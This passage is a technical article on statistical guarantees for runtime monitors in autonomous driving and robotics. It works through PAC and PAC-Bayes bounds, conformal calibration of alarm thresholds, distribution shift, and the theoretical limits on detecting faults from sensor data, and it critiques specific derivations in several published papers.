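PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". For example, γ = 2 and p = 0.9 mean that in at least 90 percent of moments, the monitor makes at most two mistakes.

Their main theorem bounds something else, the average of h. It uses Hoeffding's inequality, which applies to n independent measurements that all lie between 0 and some number N. Here N is the number of possible faults. The inequality states that

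P(measured average differs from true average by ε or more) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²/N²).

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for ε gives ε = N √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)). With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the test data, therefore,

true average ≤ measured average + N √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)).

The Apollo monitor has 16 possible faults, and Antonante and colleagues held out 165 samples for testing. For 95 percent confidence, the last term is 16 × √(ln 40/330), or about 1.7 mistakes per sample. The factor graph labelled 93.3 percent of the fault states correctly, so it made 177 mistakes in 165 samples, or 1.07 per sample. The bound is therefore about 2.8 mistakes per sample.

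This bound is so weak that a monitor that never raises an alarm can meet it. If half of all moments have five active faults and the rest have none, that monitor makes 2.5 mistakes on average. More data would tighten the bound slowly, because halving the sampling term takes four times as many samples. Reducing that term to 0.1 mistakes would take about 47,000 samples.

The samples must also have played no part in building the monitor. Putting the 1,320 training samples into the formula would give a sampling term of only 0.6, but the result would be invalid because the algorithm was fitted to them. Using the test results to choose the best algorithm causes a milder version of the same problem. Antonante and colleagues compared eight algorithms, and the factor graph was the most accurate. For a bound that holds for all eight at once, and therefore for whichever is most accurate, δ has to be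 divided by eight, which raises the sampling term to 2.1.

### A corollary that does not follow

Antonante and colleagues then derive a guarantee for single moments. Their corollary states that the graph is (γ, p)-PAC-diagnosable with

p ≥ 1 − 2 exp(−2n((γ − measured average)/N)²).

The proof sets γ equal to the true average and p equal to 1 − δ. But 1 − δ is the confidence that the test data gave a representative average, while p is meant to be the share of moments with few mistakes. These are different probabilities, and more data can raise the confidence without changing the share.

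Suppose a monitor makes no mistakes in 90 percent of moments and ten in each of the rest. It averages one mistake per moment and makes at most two mistakes 90 percent of the time, however many samples the engineers collect. With N = 16, γ = 2 and a measured average of one, the corollary gives p ≥ 45 percent for 165 samples, which happens to be true. For 1,000 samples it gives p ≥ 99.9 percent, which is false, and the bound keeps approaching 100 percent as the dataset grows.

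A weaker conclusion does follow from the average, by Markov's inequality. Every moment with at least γ + 1 mistakes adds at least γ + 1 to the total, so the share of such moments can't exceed the average divided by γ + 1. In the example, at most a third of moments can have three or more mistakes, so at least two thirds must have two or fewer, though the actual share is 90 percent.

For the Apollo monitor, the corollary would mean that at least 98 percent of moments have at most three mistakes, but Markov's inequality, applied to the bound of 2.8, supports only 31 percent.

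It is better to bound the probability of more than γ mistakes directly. Engineers can count the test moments with more than γ mistakes and apply Hoeffding's inequality to that share, which lies between 0 and 1 instead of 0 and 16. With 165 independent samples, the sampling term is about 11 percentage points. If 10 percent of the test moments had more than two mistakes, they could conclude with 95 percent confidence that the true share is at most 21 percent. This is a valid PAC-diagnosability result, and it gives separate figures for the share of moments with at most two mistakes (at least 79 percent) and the confidence that this bound holds (95 percent).

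### What the average leaves out

For any one fault,

average mistakes = share of time active × miss rate + share of time inactive × false alarm rate.

A miss and a false alarm each count as one mistake, so how much the miss rate affects the average depends on how common faults are in the data. Suppose a monitor misses 20 percent of faults and has a false alarm rate of 5 percent. If the fault is active half the time, the average is 0.125 mistakes, and misses make up 80 percent of it. If the fault is active 1 percent of the time, the average falls to about 0.05, and misses make up only 4 percent of it.

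This matters for the Apollo results because 51 percent of the training samples contain a fault. Antonante and colleagues designed the scenarios to stress the system and wanted balanced training data. A bound from such data applies to conditions where faults are present about half the time. On a road with fewer faults, the same monitor would have a different average error even if its miss and false alarm rates stayed the same.

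The bound also weights every fault equally, regardless of how dangerous it is. Four of the sixteen faults are module faults, and the reported accuracies imply that these four account for 112 of the 177 mistakes. Antonante and colleagues consider output faults more useful to know about while driving, and module faults more useful to designers and regulators. Engineers could weight the mistakes, but large weights widen the range used in Hoeffding's inequality. If mistakes about one fault count ten times and mistakes about the other fifteen count once, the range grows from 16 to 25 and the sampling term from 1.7 to 2.6.

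Another option is to judge a fault by its effect on the car's plans. In *Task-Aware Risk Estimation of Perception Failures for Autonomous Vehicles*, Antonante, Veer and colleagues (2023) start from a detected fault and construct alternative scenes, such as one that includes an obstacle the radar saw and the camera missed, then predict how the perceived and alternative scenes will develop. Their risk measure is the probability that the danger exceeds a threshold in the alternative scene, given that it doesn't in the perceived one. An undetected car therefore matters only if the planned path brings the two vehicles dangerously close. They prove PAC bounds on the estimate of this probability, but the alternatives have to include the real scene, so at least one module must have perceived it correctly. The estimate also depends on predictions of how other road users will move.

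### Samples from the same drive

Hoeffding's inequality requires independent samples. Antonante and colleagues recorded a sample every 0.3 seconds and split the samples at random, so, as they acknowledge, the datasets may contain samples only 0.3 seconds apart. A test sample may therefore have a near-copy in the training set. They measured accuracy on other moments from the same drives, so it may be lower on new drives.

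Dependence also reduces the information in the test set. The 1,650 samples yielded 1,590 overlapping pairs of consecutive samples. Each unbroken run has one fewer pair than samples, which suggests about 60 runs of roughly eight seconds each. If the monitor made the same number of mistakes throughout each run, extra samples from a run would add no information.

A safer method is to average the mistakes within each run and apply Hoeffding's inequality to those averages, so that each run counts as one measurement. With 60 independent test runs, the sampling term would be 2.8 mistakes out of a possible 16. Holding out a tenth of the runs would leave only six, and the term would be 8.9. This method still assumes the runs are independent, although they come from just ten scenarios, such as an overturned truck or two turkeys in the road.

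### Counting misses directly

For safety, engineers usually want to know the miss rate, and they can estimate it from faults alone. If the true miss rate is m, the probability of catching n independent faults in a row is (1 − m)ⁿ. That probability drops below 5 percent once m exceeds roughly 3/n, a result known as the rule of three, because ln 20 is about 3.

If a monitor catches 300 independent faults without a miss, its miss rate is below about 1 percent, with 95 percent confidence. Hoeffding's inequality would give a limit of about 7 percent from the same data, because it doesn't use the fact that misses were rare. A single miss among the 300 would raise the 1 percent limit to about 1.6 percent. Supporting a miss rate below 0.1 percent takes 3,000 faults without a miss.

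The faults have to be separate, so ten frames of the same missed pedestrian count as one. If a fault occurs once in a thousand independent moments, finding 300 faults takes about 300,000 moments. The rule also doesn't limit false alarms.

### Bounds for a trained failure predictor

When failures are rare, it is hard to spare data for testing. PAC-Bayes theory allows engineers to compute a bound from the same data they used for training, but the bound includes a penalty for how much the training changed the predictor. *Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control* (Farid, Snyder and colleagues, 2022) applies the theory to a program that uses a robot's camera images to warn that the robot is about to fail, for instance by flying into an obstacle.

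Each complete run counts as one measurement. The predictor makes an error if it gives no warning before the robot fails, or if it warns during a run that would have succeeded. Only the runs have to be independent, so it doesn't matter how similar the images within a run are.

Training starts from a prior, a probability distribution over the weights of a neural network, and produces a new distribution. The penalty depends on the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them, written KL, which measures how far training moved the distribution. With probability at least 1 − δ over the N training environments,

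expected error ≤ training error + √((KL + ln(2√N/δ))/(2N)).

With N = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the last term is 2 percentage points if KL = 0 and about 7 if KL = 100. Farid and colleagues therefore first trained the prior on separate data, so that it needed less adjustment. The bound applies to the average over predictors drawn from the final distribution, so a particular predictor may do worse. The bound holds with high confidence for the dataset the engineers have, whereas the usual guarantee from conformal prediction averages over possible datasets.

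A failure predictor can have a low total error and still miss every failure. In an example from Farid and colleagues, two numbers are drawn uniformly at random between −1 and 1. A robot observes only one of them and fails if their sum is at least 1. Failure happens 12.5 percent of the time, but whatever the robot observes, success is at least as likely as failure. The predictor with the lowest total error therefore never warns. It is wrong only 12.5 percent of the time, but it misses every failure, and more data would not change that.

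Their remedy is a second theorem, which bounds a weighted sum of the miss rate and the false alarm rate, or either one alone. This bound needs many more runs when failures are rare. For the miss rate, the published formula divides the PAC-Bayes penalty by a lower estimate of the failure rate. If a robot fails in 0.1 percent of runs, keeping the penalty to 10 percentage points takes about 700 million runs, even with KL = 0. Farid and colleagues remark that a fixed number of failures is enough for a given confidence, but their formula requires more failures as the failure rate drops. The remark would be roughly right for a bound computed only from the failed runs, which would need about 330 failures, or 330,000 runs. They acknowledge that policies with success rates around 99.9 percent are a problem for statistical methods in general.

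Rare events cause similar problems for other PAC guarantees. *ProbGuard* (2025) describes a monitor that predicts danger from a learned table of how often a system moves between states. In the driving data, moves between different states had probabilities below 1 in 100,000, and the stronger version of the guarantee required an impractically large sample. Neither version covers errors caused by a poor choice of states.

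The PAC-Bayes bounds for failure predictors also assume that the robot's future environments come from the same distribution as its training environments, so they don't cover a drone that was trained indoors and then flies in wind.

### Detecting a shift by its cost

An earlier paper, *Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning* (Farid, Veer and colleagues, 2021), addresses this assumption. Its method trains a robot's control policy with a PAC-Bayes upper bound on the policy's expected cost. Cost ranges from 0 to 1, and a failed grasp might have a cost of 1. If the cost in new environments is clearly above the bound, the conditions have probably changed. The method counts a change as a shift only if it raises the expected cost, so different lighting that doesn't affect the robot should not set off the alarm.

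Suppose the bound is 0.1 and holds with 99 percent confidence. The robot then tries n new environments, and the detector declares a shift if

average cost > 0.1 + √(ln(1/δ′)/(2n)).

With δ′ = 0.04, the monitor has at most a 5 percent chance of declaring a shift when there is none. For ten attempts the threshold is 0.50, so the robot has to fail six times before the monitor declares a shift. That may be acceptable for a robot arm picking up mugs, but not for a car if each failure is a collision. Farid and colleagues suggest using predicted costs in future work.

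The detector can also answer "unknown", which doesn't count as an error under its guaranteed false negative rate. The guarantee limits only how often the detector declares that conditions are no worse when they are worse, so a detector that always answered "unknown" would satisfy it. Suppose conditions change and the failure rate rises to 40 percent. The detector declares a shift only if the robot fails at least six times in ten, which happens 17 percent of the time. The other 83 percent of the time it answers "unknown", so if only a declared shift triggers the fallback, the miss rate is 83 percent.

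Farid and colleagues' theorem guarantees that the detector declares a shift in at most 5 percent of deployments where conditions are unchanged. They describe the 5 percent as the chance that conditions are unchanged once the detector has declared a shift, but that chance can be much higher. If only one deployment in a hundred involves a real shift, a detector at the 5 percent limit would raise about five false alarms for every true one, even if it caught every shift.

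## Setting an alarm threshold with a guaranteed miss rate

By the rule of three, engineers must test a monitor on about 300 faults without a miss to be 95 percent confident that its miss rate is under 1 percent, and they must choose the alarm threshold before the test. Conformal prediction, a statistical method that ranks past cases, needs only 99 faults, which it uses both to set the threshold and to bound the miss rate at 1 percent. It needs fewer because its bound holds only on average over the calibration sets that the engineers might have collected.

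### Ranking known failures

Luo and colleagues demonstrate the method on a system that warns drivers when another car is about to get too close. The program Trajectron++ forecasts how nearby road users will move, and the system turns the forecast into a safety score, roughly the predicted distance to the nearest road user. The system warns the driver whenever the score is at or below a threshold. Forecasts can be wrong, so some situations that score above the threshold still become dangerous.

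Conformal calibration chooses the threshold in four steps:

1. Collect n recorded situations that did become dangerous.
2. Compute the score that each one had before the danger developed.
3. Sort the scores.
4. Set the threshold at the highest score, which belongs to the least alarming of the known failures.

If five failures score 3, 4, 6, 9 and 14, for example, the threshold is 14. The system misses the next failure only if that failure's score is above 14.

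The proof relies on symmetry. Put the new failure together with the n known ones. If they are exchangeable, each of the n + 1 failures is equally likely to have the highest score, and the system misses the new one only if it ranks first. Therefore

P(miss) = P(new score > all n known scores) ≤ 1/(n + 1).

The two sides are equal if no scores are tied. By the same argument, a threshold at the k-th highest score gives a miss rate of at most k/(n + 1).

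Luo and colleagues' rule adds a safety margin of 1/(n + 1). With 99 failures and a 1 percent target, their rule would make the system warn constantly, although the threshold above already meets the target.

The method also works for a perception monitor, with recorded perception faults as the failures. The score can be any number that tends to be low when perception is wrong, such as how closely the camera and lidar obstacle lists match.

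The proof doesn't depend on how good the score is or how common failures are. This is an advantage over the bound on average error, which changes with the share of faults in the data. So engineers can deliberately look for failures, as long as the mix they collect matches the mix the car will encounter.

### The cost in labelled failures

The table shows how many failures are needed to meet a target miss rate on average, and how many are needed for 95 percent confidence that the finished monitor meets it. Both counts assume the threshold is set at the least alarming of those failures. The last column assumes one failure per 100 hours of driving.

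| Target miss rate | Failures, on average | Failures, with 95% confidence | Hours of driving for the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 59 | 1,900 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 | 9,900 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 | 99,900 |
| 0.01% | 9,999 | 29,956 | 999,900 |

The first two columns of failures differ because a calibration set can be unrepresentative by chance. A monitor calibrated on 99 failures misses more than 3 percent of failures only if all 99 score below the level that 3 percent of all failures exceed. If the failures are independent, the probability of this is 0.97⁹⁹, or 4.9 percent. By the same calculation, 37 percent of calibration sets yield a monitor that misses more than 1 percent. The average miss rate is still 1 percent because the other sets yield monitors that miss less than that.

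Using more failures to set the threshold reduces this spread. With 999 failures and the threshold at the tenth highest score, the average miss rate is again 1 percent, but only one set of failures in twenty gives a miss rate above about 1.6 percent.

These have to be separate failures, as with the rule of three. A new version of the perception software may also fail in different scenes, so engineers can't assume the old collection still represents its failures.

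Luo and colleagues tested the warning system on two real driving datasets, nuScenes and one from Lyft, with only about 50 to 70 failures for calibration. They took one trajectory from each scene to avoid near-copies. The average miss rates stayed within the theoretical bound. But they had pooled and shuffled the scenes before splitting them into calibration and test sets, which makes the two sets exchangeable by construction. The result therefore confirms that the method works when its exchangeability assumption holds. It doesn't show how a system calibrated in Boston and Singapore, where the nuScenes data come from, would perform in a third city.

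### Why the false alarm rate can still be high

The guarantee holds for any score, including a useless one. Luo and colleagues showed this with a robot that picks up objects. The score was a neural network's estimate of the chance that a grasp would succeed. The system raised false alarms for 11 percent of successful grasps at a miss rate of 5 percent, and for 4 percent at a miss rate of 10 percent. When they replaced the score with random numbers, the miss rate stayed within its bound, but the system raised false alarms for 90 to 95 percent of successful grasps.

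If a monitor's scores are random, they have the same distribution for failures and successes, so a threshold that catches 95 percent of failures also flags 95 percent of successes. A guaranteed miss rate is therefore no evidence that a monitor can distinguish failures from successes.

Setting the threshold from too few failures also leads to false alarms. Luo and colleagues prove that if a system uses only the order of the scores and guarantees a miss rate of at most ε from n failures, its false alarm rate is at least 1 − (n + 1)ε. With 50 failures and a 1 percent target, the false alarm rate is at least 49 percent, however good the score is. The system can reach this limit only by raising an alarm at random 49 percent of the time and using the threshold otherwise. With 99 failures, the limit drops to zero, and the false alarm rate depends on how good the score is.

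A threshold set at the score of the least alarming failure is also sensitive to a single odd case. If one of the 99 failures looked perfectly safe beforehand, or someone mislabelled a safe case as a failure, the threshold rises to that case's score and the monitor may raise an alarm almost everywhere. With more examples of failures, engineers can set the threshold at, for example, the tenth highest score, so one such case has little effect.

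Engineers can instead set the threshold by ranking the scores of fault-free cases, as the robot failure detectors FAIL-Detect and SAFE do with successful runs. This bounds the false alarm rate but not the miss rate. Reducing both rates requires a score that better separates faulty cases from fault-free ones.

### Each weather and each place

The miss rate is also an average over driving conditions, so a monitor can meet the guarantee while missing every failure in fog. Barber and colleagues (2019) asked whether a requirement weaker than a guarantee for every input would prevent this. They required the error rate to be at most α in every group that makes up at least a share δ of all cases. With α = 5 percent and δ = 10 percent, no group containing at least a tenth of the cases could have an error rate above 5 percent.

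There is a simple way to achieve this, which is to reduce the overall error rate to αδ, here 0.5 percent. Even if all the errors fall within a single tenth of the cases, the error rate there is at most 0.5/10, or 5 percent. Barber and colleagues prove that no method can do much better without assumptions about how the data arise. Their theorem concerns prediction intervals, such as a range for a patient's blood pressure. If the inputs are continuous, the average width of the intervals is at least the smallest value, for c between 0 and 1, of

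(1 − α)/(1 − cα) × L(1 − cαδ),

where L(p) is the smallest average width that could cover a share p of the outcomes if the distribution were known. At c = 1, this is the width for an overall error rate of αδ. Smaller values of c allow for methods that sometimes give an empty interval at random, which meets the requirement but isn't useful.

Suppose a finished monitor misses 1 percent of failures and always gives the same response to the same input. The failures it misses, together with some that it catches, can form a group containing 10 percent of all failures. The miss rate in that group is 10 percent. To keep the miss rate at or below 5 percent in every group of that size, the monitor can miss at most 0.5 percent of failures overall. Conformal calibration then needs 199 failures instead of 19. To give the same protection to every group containing 1 percent of failures, it needs 1,999.

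Most of these groups are arbitrary collections of scenes and have no practical interest. Choosing the groups in advance is more practical, but each group then needs its own threshold, set from its own failures. A 1 percent guarantee for five kinds of weather, by day and by night, in ten cities takes 99 failures in each of 100 groups, or 9,900 failures. Rare groups take the longest to collect. If 2 percent of failures occur in dense fog, engineers would have to collect about 4,950 failures to get 99 in fog, unless they drive in fog on purpose.

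Groups can also overlap. Barber and colleagues' method then uses the widest interval required by any group that a case belongs to, which for a monitor means the most cautious threshold. This works well only if the list of groups is simple compared with the amount of data. For example, engineers might want a guarantee for every set of similar images, meaning all images within some distance of a central one. For greyscale images of 64 by 64 pixels, another theorem in the paper implies that this is no easier than protecting every possible group, unless there are more than 2,047 examples.

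### From single frames to whole drives

A guarantee for each frame is a poor guide to the risk over a whole drive, because it doesn't determine whether misses cluster. If a drive contains 20 frames with faults and the monitor has a 5 percent chance of missing each one, the chance of at least one miss is 5 percent if the misses always occur together, 64 percent if they are independent, and 100 percent if no drive ever has more than one.

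One remedy is to divide the permitted error among the frames. *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification* (Lindemann, Qin and colleagues, 2022) compares this with a method that calibrates on whole trajectories. In one test, a monitor predicted whether a simulated F-16 fighter jet would stay above an altitude of 750 metres for the next 200 time steps, or two seconds. Dividing a permitted error of 5 percent among the 200 steps leaves 0.025 percent for each, which requires at least 3,999 calibration flights.

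The whole-trajectory method gives each flight a single score:

score = predicted margin − actual margin,

where the margin is the lowest altitude in the period minus 750 metres. A high score means that the prediction was too optimistic. Calibration finds a value C that the next flight's score exceeds with a probability of at most 5 percent, and the monitor declares a flight safe only if its predicted margin is greater than C. At this error level, 19 flights are enough. How much the altitudes within a flight depend on one another doesn't matter, because only the flights have to be independent.

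This also works for more complicated requirements. Signal temporal logic, a formal language for conditions over time, can state that a car that strays from the centre of its lane must return within five seconds and stay there for another five. It assigns every trajectory a margin by which it meets or fails the requirement. But this single number doesn't show which part of the requirement is at risk, whereas separate bounds for each step do.

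In four of 100 test flights, the prediction was too optimistic by more than C, but every flight the monitor declared safe was safe. Lindemann and colleagues tested two lane-keeping controllers in a driving simulator, on 100 drives each. For the first requirement, staying within a set distance of the lane's centre, the monitor wrongly declared one of the 200 drives safe.

Lindemann and colleagues prove that at most 5 percent of all trajectories are both unsafe and declared safe by the monitor. Their theorem is worded as if it showed something stronger, that any trajectory declared safe will be safe with a probability of at least 95 percent. The proven guarantee does not limit the miss rate, although it is easy to misread that way. If only 1 percent of trajectories are unsafe, a monitor that declares everything safe meets the guarantee and misses every failure. Limiting the miss rate to 5 percent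 would then mean limiting the share of trajectories that are both unsafe and declared safe to 0.05 percent, which takes 1,999 trajectories. About 20 of them would be unsafe, so this approach needs nearly the same number of failures as ranking 19 failures directly.

The gap shows up in driving data. In *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations*, Hoxha, Schön and colleagues (2026) built monitors that use only images to estimate quantities such as the clearance in front of the car. They tested the monitors on 8.8-second scenarios from Waymo, the robotaxi company, using overhead images rendered from the recordings. For one safety requirement, 96 percent of moments were safe, and the monitor's 90 percent guarantee held. Yet the monitor certified 31.9 percent of the unsafe moments as safe. These were only 1.3 percent of all moments, well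 within the permitted 10 percent.

That guarantee applied to a random moment in each scenario. Hoxha and colleagues also calibrated the monitors on the worst error in each scenario, so that the bound covers every moment at once with 90 percent probability. These monitors never certified an unsafe moment in the tests, but they certified far fewer safe ones. A requirement on front clearance over the last 16 time steps was met throughout the data, but the share of moments that one monitor certified as safe fell from 85.5 to 40.7 percent. A car that triggered its fallback at every uncertified moment would therefore do so most of the time.

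The method still requires whole scenarios to be exchangeable, though not individual frames. The calibration and test scenarios were random samples from the same part of the dataset, so the experiment didn't test how the method performs when conditions change.

In *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025) try to make whole-trajectory bounds less cautious. A single bound on the perception error has to cover the worst situations, such as blurred images at high speed, so they divide the vehicle's possible states into regions and calculate an error bound for each. They use these bounds to find every state the vehicle could reach, and the result covers the whole trajectory with a chosen probability. On a simulated car with a camera and a one-tenth-scale racing car with lidar, the sets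 of reachable states were much smaller than with bounds that vary only over time.

This approach allows perception errors to depend on the state and on earlier errors, but it requires independent trajectories, a known model of how the vehicle moves and a fixed controller. A new controller could steer the vehicle into different states, where perception errors may follow a different pattern.

*Conformal shielding*, by contrast, does not assume that the vehicle knows its state. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) describes a system that guides aircraft on taxiways with neural network perception. For each observation, the system computes a set of possible states that contains the true one with a chosen probability, and it allows an action only if the action is safe in all of them. The probability applies to each observation separately, so it does not carry over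 to a long taxi route, just as a bound for single frames does not carry over to a whole drive.

### When conditions change

Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift*, replace exchangeability with the assumption that the calibration conditions and the later ones differ by no more than a known amount. If their total variation distance is d, the miss rate can rise by at most d, so engineers who want at most 1 percent can calibrate for 1 percent minus d. (The penalty of 2d − d² in Barber and colleagues' later work is larger because it allows every calibration case to come from a different distribution.)

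The number of failures needed rises from 99 to 1/(0.01 − d) − 1, which is 199 for d = 0.5 percent and 999 for d = 0.9 percent. If d is 1 percent or more, no amount of data is enough, and the monitor has to raise an alarm every time.

Even small changes can exceed this limit. In Zhao and colleagues' main experiment, a simulated robot arm picked up a box from a random position in a 20-by-20-centimetre square. For the new conditions, they moved the square by one centimetre along each axis. The two squares overlap by about 90 percent, so the distance between the distributions of starting positions is almost 10 percent. The scores may differ by less, because a change in the box's position doesn't necessarily affect the prediction error.

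The engineers also have to know d. Zhao and colleagues estimated it from 800 trajectories in each set of conditions, but anyone with 800 trajectories from the new conditions could calibrate on those instead. The method is more useful when d comes from another source, such as earlier comparisons between a simulator and the real robot. Estimating d from the scores alone can fail because some changes don't affect the scores, a problem known as conformal blindness.

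Adaptive methods make no assumption about how conditions change. Instead, they adjust the threshold after every outcome. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, use the rule

new level = old level + γ × (target − error),

where the level is the error rate that the method currently calibrates for, and the error is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise. With a target of 1 percent and γ = 0.005, the value in their experiments, a miss lowers the level by 0.495 percentage points and a catch raises it by 0.005. One miss therefore offsets 99 catches. Three misses in a row take the level from 1 percent to below zero, and the monitor then raises an alarm every time until the level recovers.

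After T outcomes, the average error rate differs from the target by at most

(max(starting level, 1 − starting level) + γ)/(γT).

This bound holds for any sequence of data, even one an adversary chose. In the example, the bound equals 199/T, so it is still about 20 percentage points after 1,000 faults and falls to one percentage point only after 19,900. Larger values of γ tighten the bound faster but make the threshold less stable.

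A long-run average also allows bad behaviour along the way. A monitor that catches 99 faults and raises no alarm for the hundredth, whatever it is, has a miss rate of exactly 1 percent. If the monitor catches everything for a long time, the rule keeps raising the level, which makes the threshold more lenient, until misses occur again. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), a follow-up, adds bounds for shorter periods, which depend on how quickly conditions change.

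Gui, Barber and Ma (2026), in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, show that guaranteeing a very tight bound on the average miss rate makes a monitor perform worse, even when conditions are stable. A monitor that misses each of 10,000 independent faults with a probability of 1 percent will miss about 100, give or take 10. To guarantee a total much closer to 100, it has to become stricter after too many misses and more lenient after too few, so its miss rate at any one moment keeps moving away from 1 percent. Gui and colleagues prove that the permitted deviation from the target average can shrink in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of faults, and a method can still do about as well as ordinary conformal prediction on stable data. Any tighter limit makes it do worse.

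*Monitor and Recover* (Lin and Lee, 2025) describes an adaptive monitor for simulated self-driving cars that also keeps retraining its trajectory predictor. The monitor caught most violations even after conditions changed, and the retraining reduced false alarms, though it was still too slow to run in real time.

Adaptive methods need to know the true outcome after every step. Gibbs and Candès tested theirs on stock market volatility, where the outcome is available the next day. On the road, some misses go unnoticed, and if the method records one as a success, it loosens the threshold when it should tighten it.

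## What no monitor can detect from its observations

A better score can reduce a monitor's false alarms at the same miss rate, but no score can separate faults from fault-free cases that produce the same data. Some faults are therefore undetectable by any monitor using a given set of sensors, and others are detectable only under assumptions about how conditions can change.

### Two situations with the same sensor data

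Suppose a car with only cameras is driving on an unlit road. The road ahead may be empty, or a pedestrian in dark clothes may be standing just beyond the headlights' reach. If the images are identical in both cases, the perception system reports a clear road both times, which is wrong if the pedestrian is there. The network's output and internal activity are also identical, so a monitor that analyses them along with the images cannot tell the two cases apart. If it raises an alarm, the alarm is false when the road is empty, and if it stays silent, it misses the fault when the pedestrian is there. Raising the alarm at random with probability q doesn't help, because the false alarm rate is then q and the miss rate is 1 − q, which always add up to one.

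Observations with and without a fault usually overlap only partly. Let P₀ be the distribution of observations without a fault, P₁ the distribution with a fault, and d the total variation distance between them.

**Theorem.** For every monitor, miss rate + false alarm rate ≥ 1 − d.

**Proof.** Let q(x) be the probability that the monitor raises an alarm when it observes x. The share of faults it catches, minus its false alarm rate, is the sum over all x of q(x) × (P₁(x) − P₀(x)). Since q(x) lies between 0 and 1, this sum is largest if the monitor always raises an alarm where P₁(x) > P₀(x) and never elsewhere. The sum is then the probability of that set of observations under P₁ minus its probability under P₀, which is d. So (1 − miss rate) − false alarm rate ≤ d. ∎

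Suppose d = 0.9 and the engineers allow a false alarm rate of 0.01 percent, or 3.6 false alarms an hour at ten checks a second. The miss rate is then at least 1 − 0.9 − 0.0001, or 9.99 percent. For a miss rate of 1 percent at the same false alarm rate, d would have to be at least 0.9899.

The real miss rate can be much higher than this minimum. Suppose the monitor observes a single number that follows a bell curve in fault-free cases and the same curve, shifted up by 3.29 standard deviations, when there is a fault. This also gives d = 0.9. With the threshold halfway between the two peaks, both error rates are 5 percent. But if the engineers raise the threshold until the false alarm rate is 0.01 percent, the monitor misses 67 percent of faults.

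In Farid and colleagues' example, a robot observes only one of two random numbers and fails if their sum is at least 1. Here d is 9/14, so the rates of missed failures and false alarms add up to at least 36 percent. A predictor that warns whenever the visible number is above 0.25 reaches this limit, missing 6 percent of failures and raising false alarms in 29 percent of successful runs.

A larger neural network can't increase d, because processing the observations can only preserve or lose the differences between P₀ and P₁. A sensor that measures something new can increase d. For example, a thermal camera might detect the pedestrian in the dark. Watching for longer can also help, but it delays the alarm.

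Engineers rarely know d, but any monitor they test gives a lower bound on it. Luo and colleagues' grasping system had a miss rate of 5 percent and a false alarm rate of 11 percent, so d was at least about 0.84 for successful and failed grasps. Poor results don't show that d is small, since a better monitor might exist, so an upper bound has to come from a model of the sensor.

### What a sensor allows any controller to achieve

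A similar limit applies to the robot's actions. *Fundamental Limits for Sensor-Based Robot Control* (Majumdar, Mei and Pacelli, 2022) defines a measure of how much task-relevant information a sensor provides, and proves that this amount limits the expected reward of any single decision. The proof uses a generalised form of Fano's inequality, which relates information to the probability of error.

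A simple version of such a bound applies to rewards between 0 and 1. Let b be the best average reward the robot could get without the sensor, and let I be the mutual information, in bits, between the sensor reading and the state of the world. If R is the average reward with the sensor, and R is at least b, then

R log₂(R/b) + (1 − R) log₂((1 − R)/(1 − b)) ≤ I.

Suppose an obstacle is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and the car has to swerve to the free side. Without a sensor it succeeds half the time, so b = 0.5. One bit of information is enough to succeed every time. With half a bit, no controller can succeed more than 89 percent of the time, and with a tenth of a bit, no more than 68 percent.

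Majumdar and colleagues extended their bound to tasks with many steps using dynamic programming, which splits a long problem into one-step problems. They calculated the bound for three tasks, including catching a falling object and avoiding obstacles with a noisy depth sensor. They also built controllers for these tasks, and the best possible reward lies between what those controllers achieved and the bound.

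The bound also applies to a monitor and its fallback, because they are part of the controller. A car could avoid every collision by never moving, so a reward that counts only safety would be close to 1 even without a sensor. The bound becomes informative when the reward also counts progress towards the destination.

### When the truth changes but the inputs do not

Operators can collect millions of images from the road, but mostly without labels that show what was really there. Unlabeled images alone can reveal a change in the inputs, but not a change in the relation between the inputs and the truth.

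Suppose a radar module ignores a certain echo because it nearly always comes from steel plates in the road. Road crews then remove the plates, and stopped cars start producing the same echo just as often. The module's inputs and outputs have the same distribution as before, but ignoring the echo is now dangerous.

*Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) simulated this kind of change in records of 1.37 million loans. Four label-free measures of change, based on the inputs and the model's scores, did not respond at all. This was inevitable because the simulation left the inputs unchanged, so the result illustrates the limit but isn't independent evidence for it.

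Even when the inputs change, they may not show whether accuracy has risen or fallen. In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) consider an engineer who knows the old data perfectly, including the labels, and also knows the exact distribution of the new inputs. They prove that the engineer can determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the new data only if the assumptions about the change allow exactly one relation between inputs and labels.

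A made-up example shows why. Suppose half the shapes in a camera module's training data are pedestrians. Of the pedestrians, 90 percent look upright, as do 30 percent of the other objects. The module labels every upright shape a pedestrian, so it is wrong 20 percent of the time. In a new town, the share of upright shapes falls from 60 to 42 percent. There are at least two possible explanations:

| What changed | What stayed the same | New error rate |
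|---|---|---|
| Only 20 percent of shapes are pedestrians | How pedestrians and other objects look | 26% |
| Upright shapes are rarer | How likely a shape of each kind is to be a pedestrian | 18% |

Statisticians call the change in the top row label shift and the one below it covariate shift. The module has become worse in one case and better in the other, but the unlabelled data are the same, so no method using only these data can give the right answer in both cases.

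Garg and colleagues nevertheless propose a method that often works. It uses labelled data to find a confidence threshold where the share of examples below it equals the classifier's error rate. It then predicts that the error rate on new data will equal the share of new examples below that threshold. On most of their image and text datasets, the prediction was off by less than 6 percentage points on average. Predictions were less accurate when familiar classes contained new kinds of members, which on the road might be a type of truck absent from training. In these cases, the best version of the method was off by an average of about 7 to 18 points, depending on which of four datasets was used. An engineer can't tell from the unlabelled data alone whether a particular prediction is accurate.

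### Guarantees without new labels

Some methods give guarantees without labels from the new conditions by assuming that the relation between inputs and true labels is simple enough to learn and stays the same.

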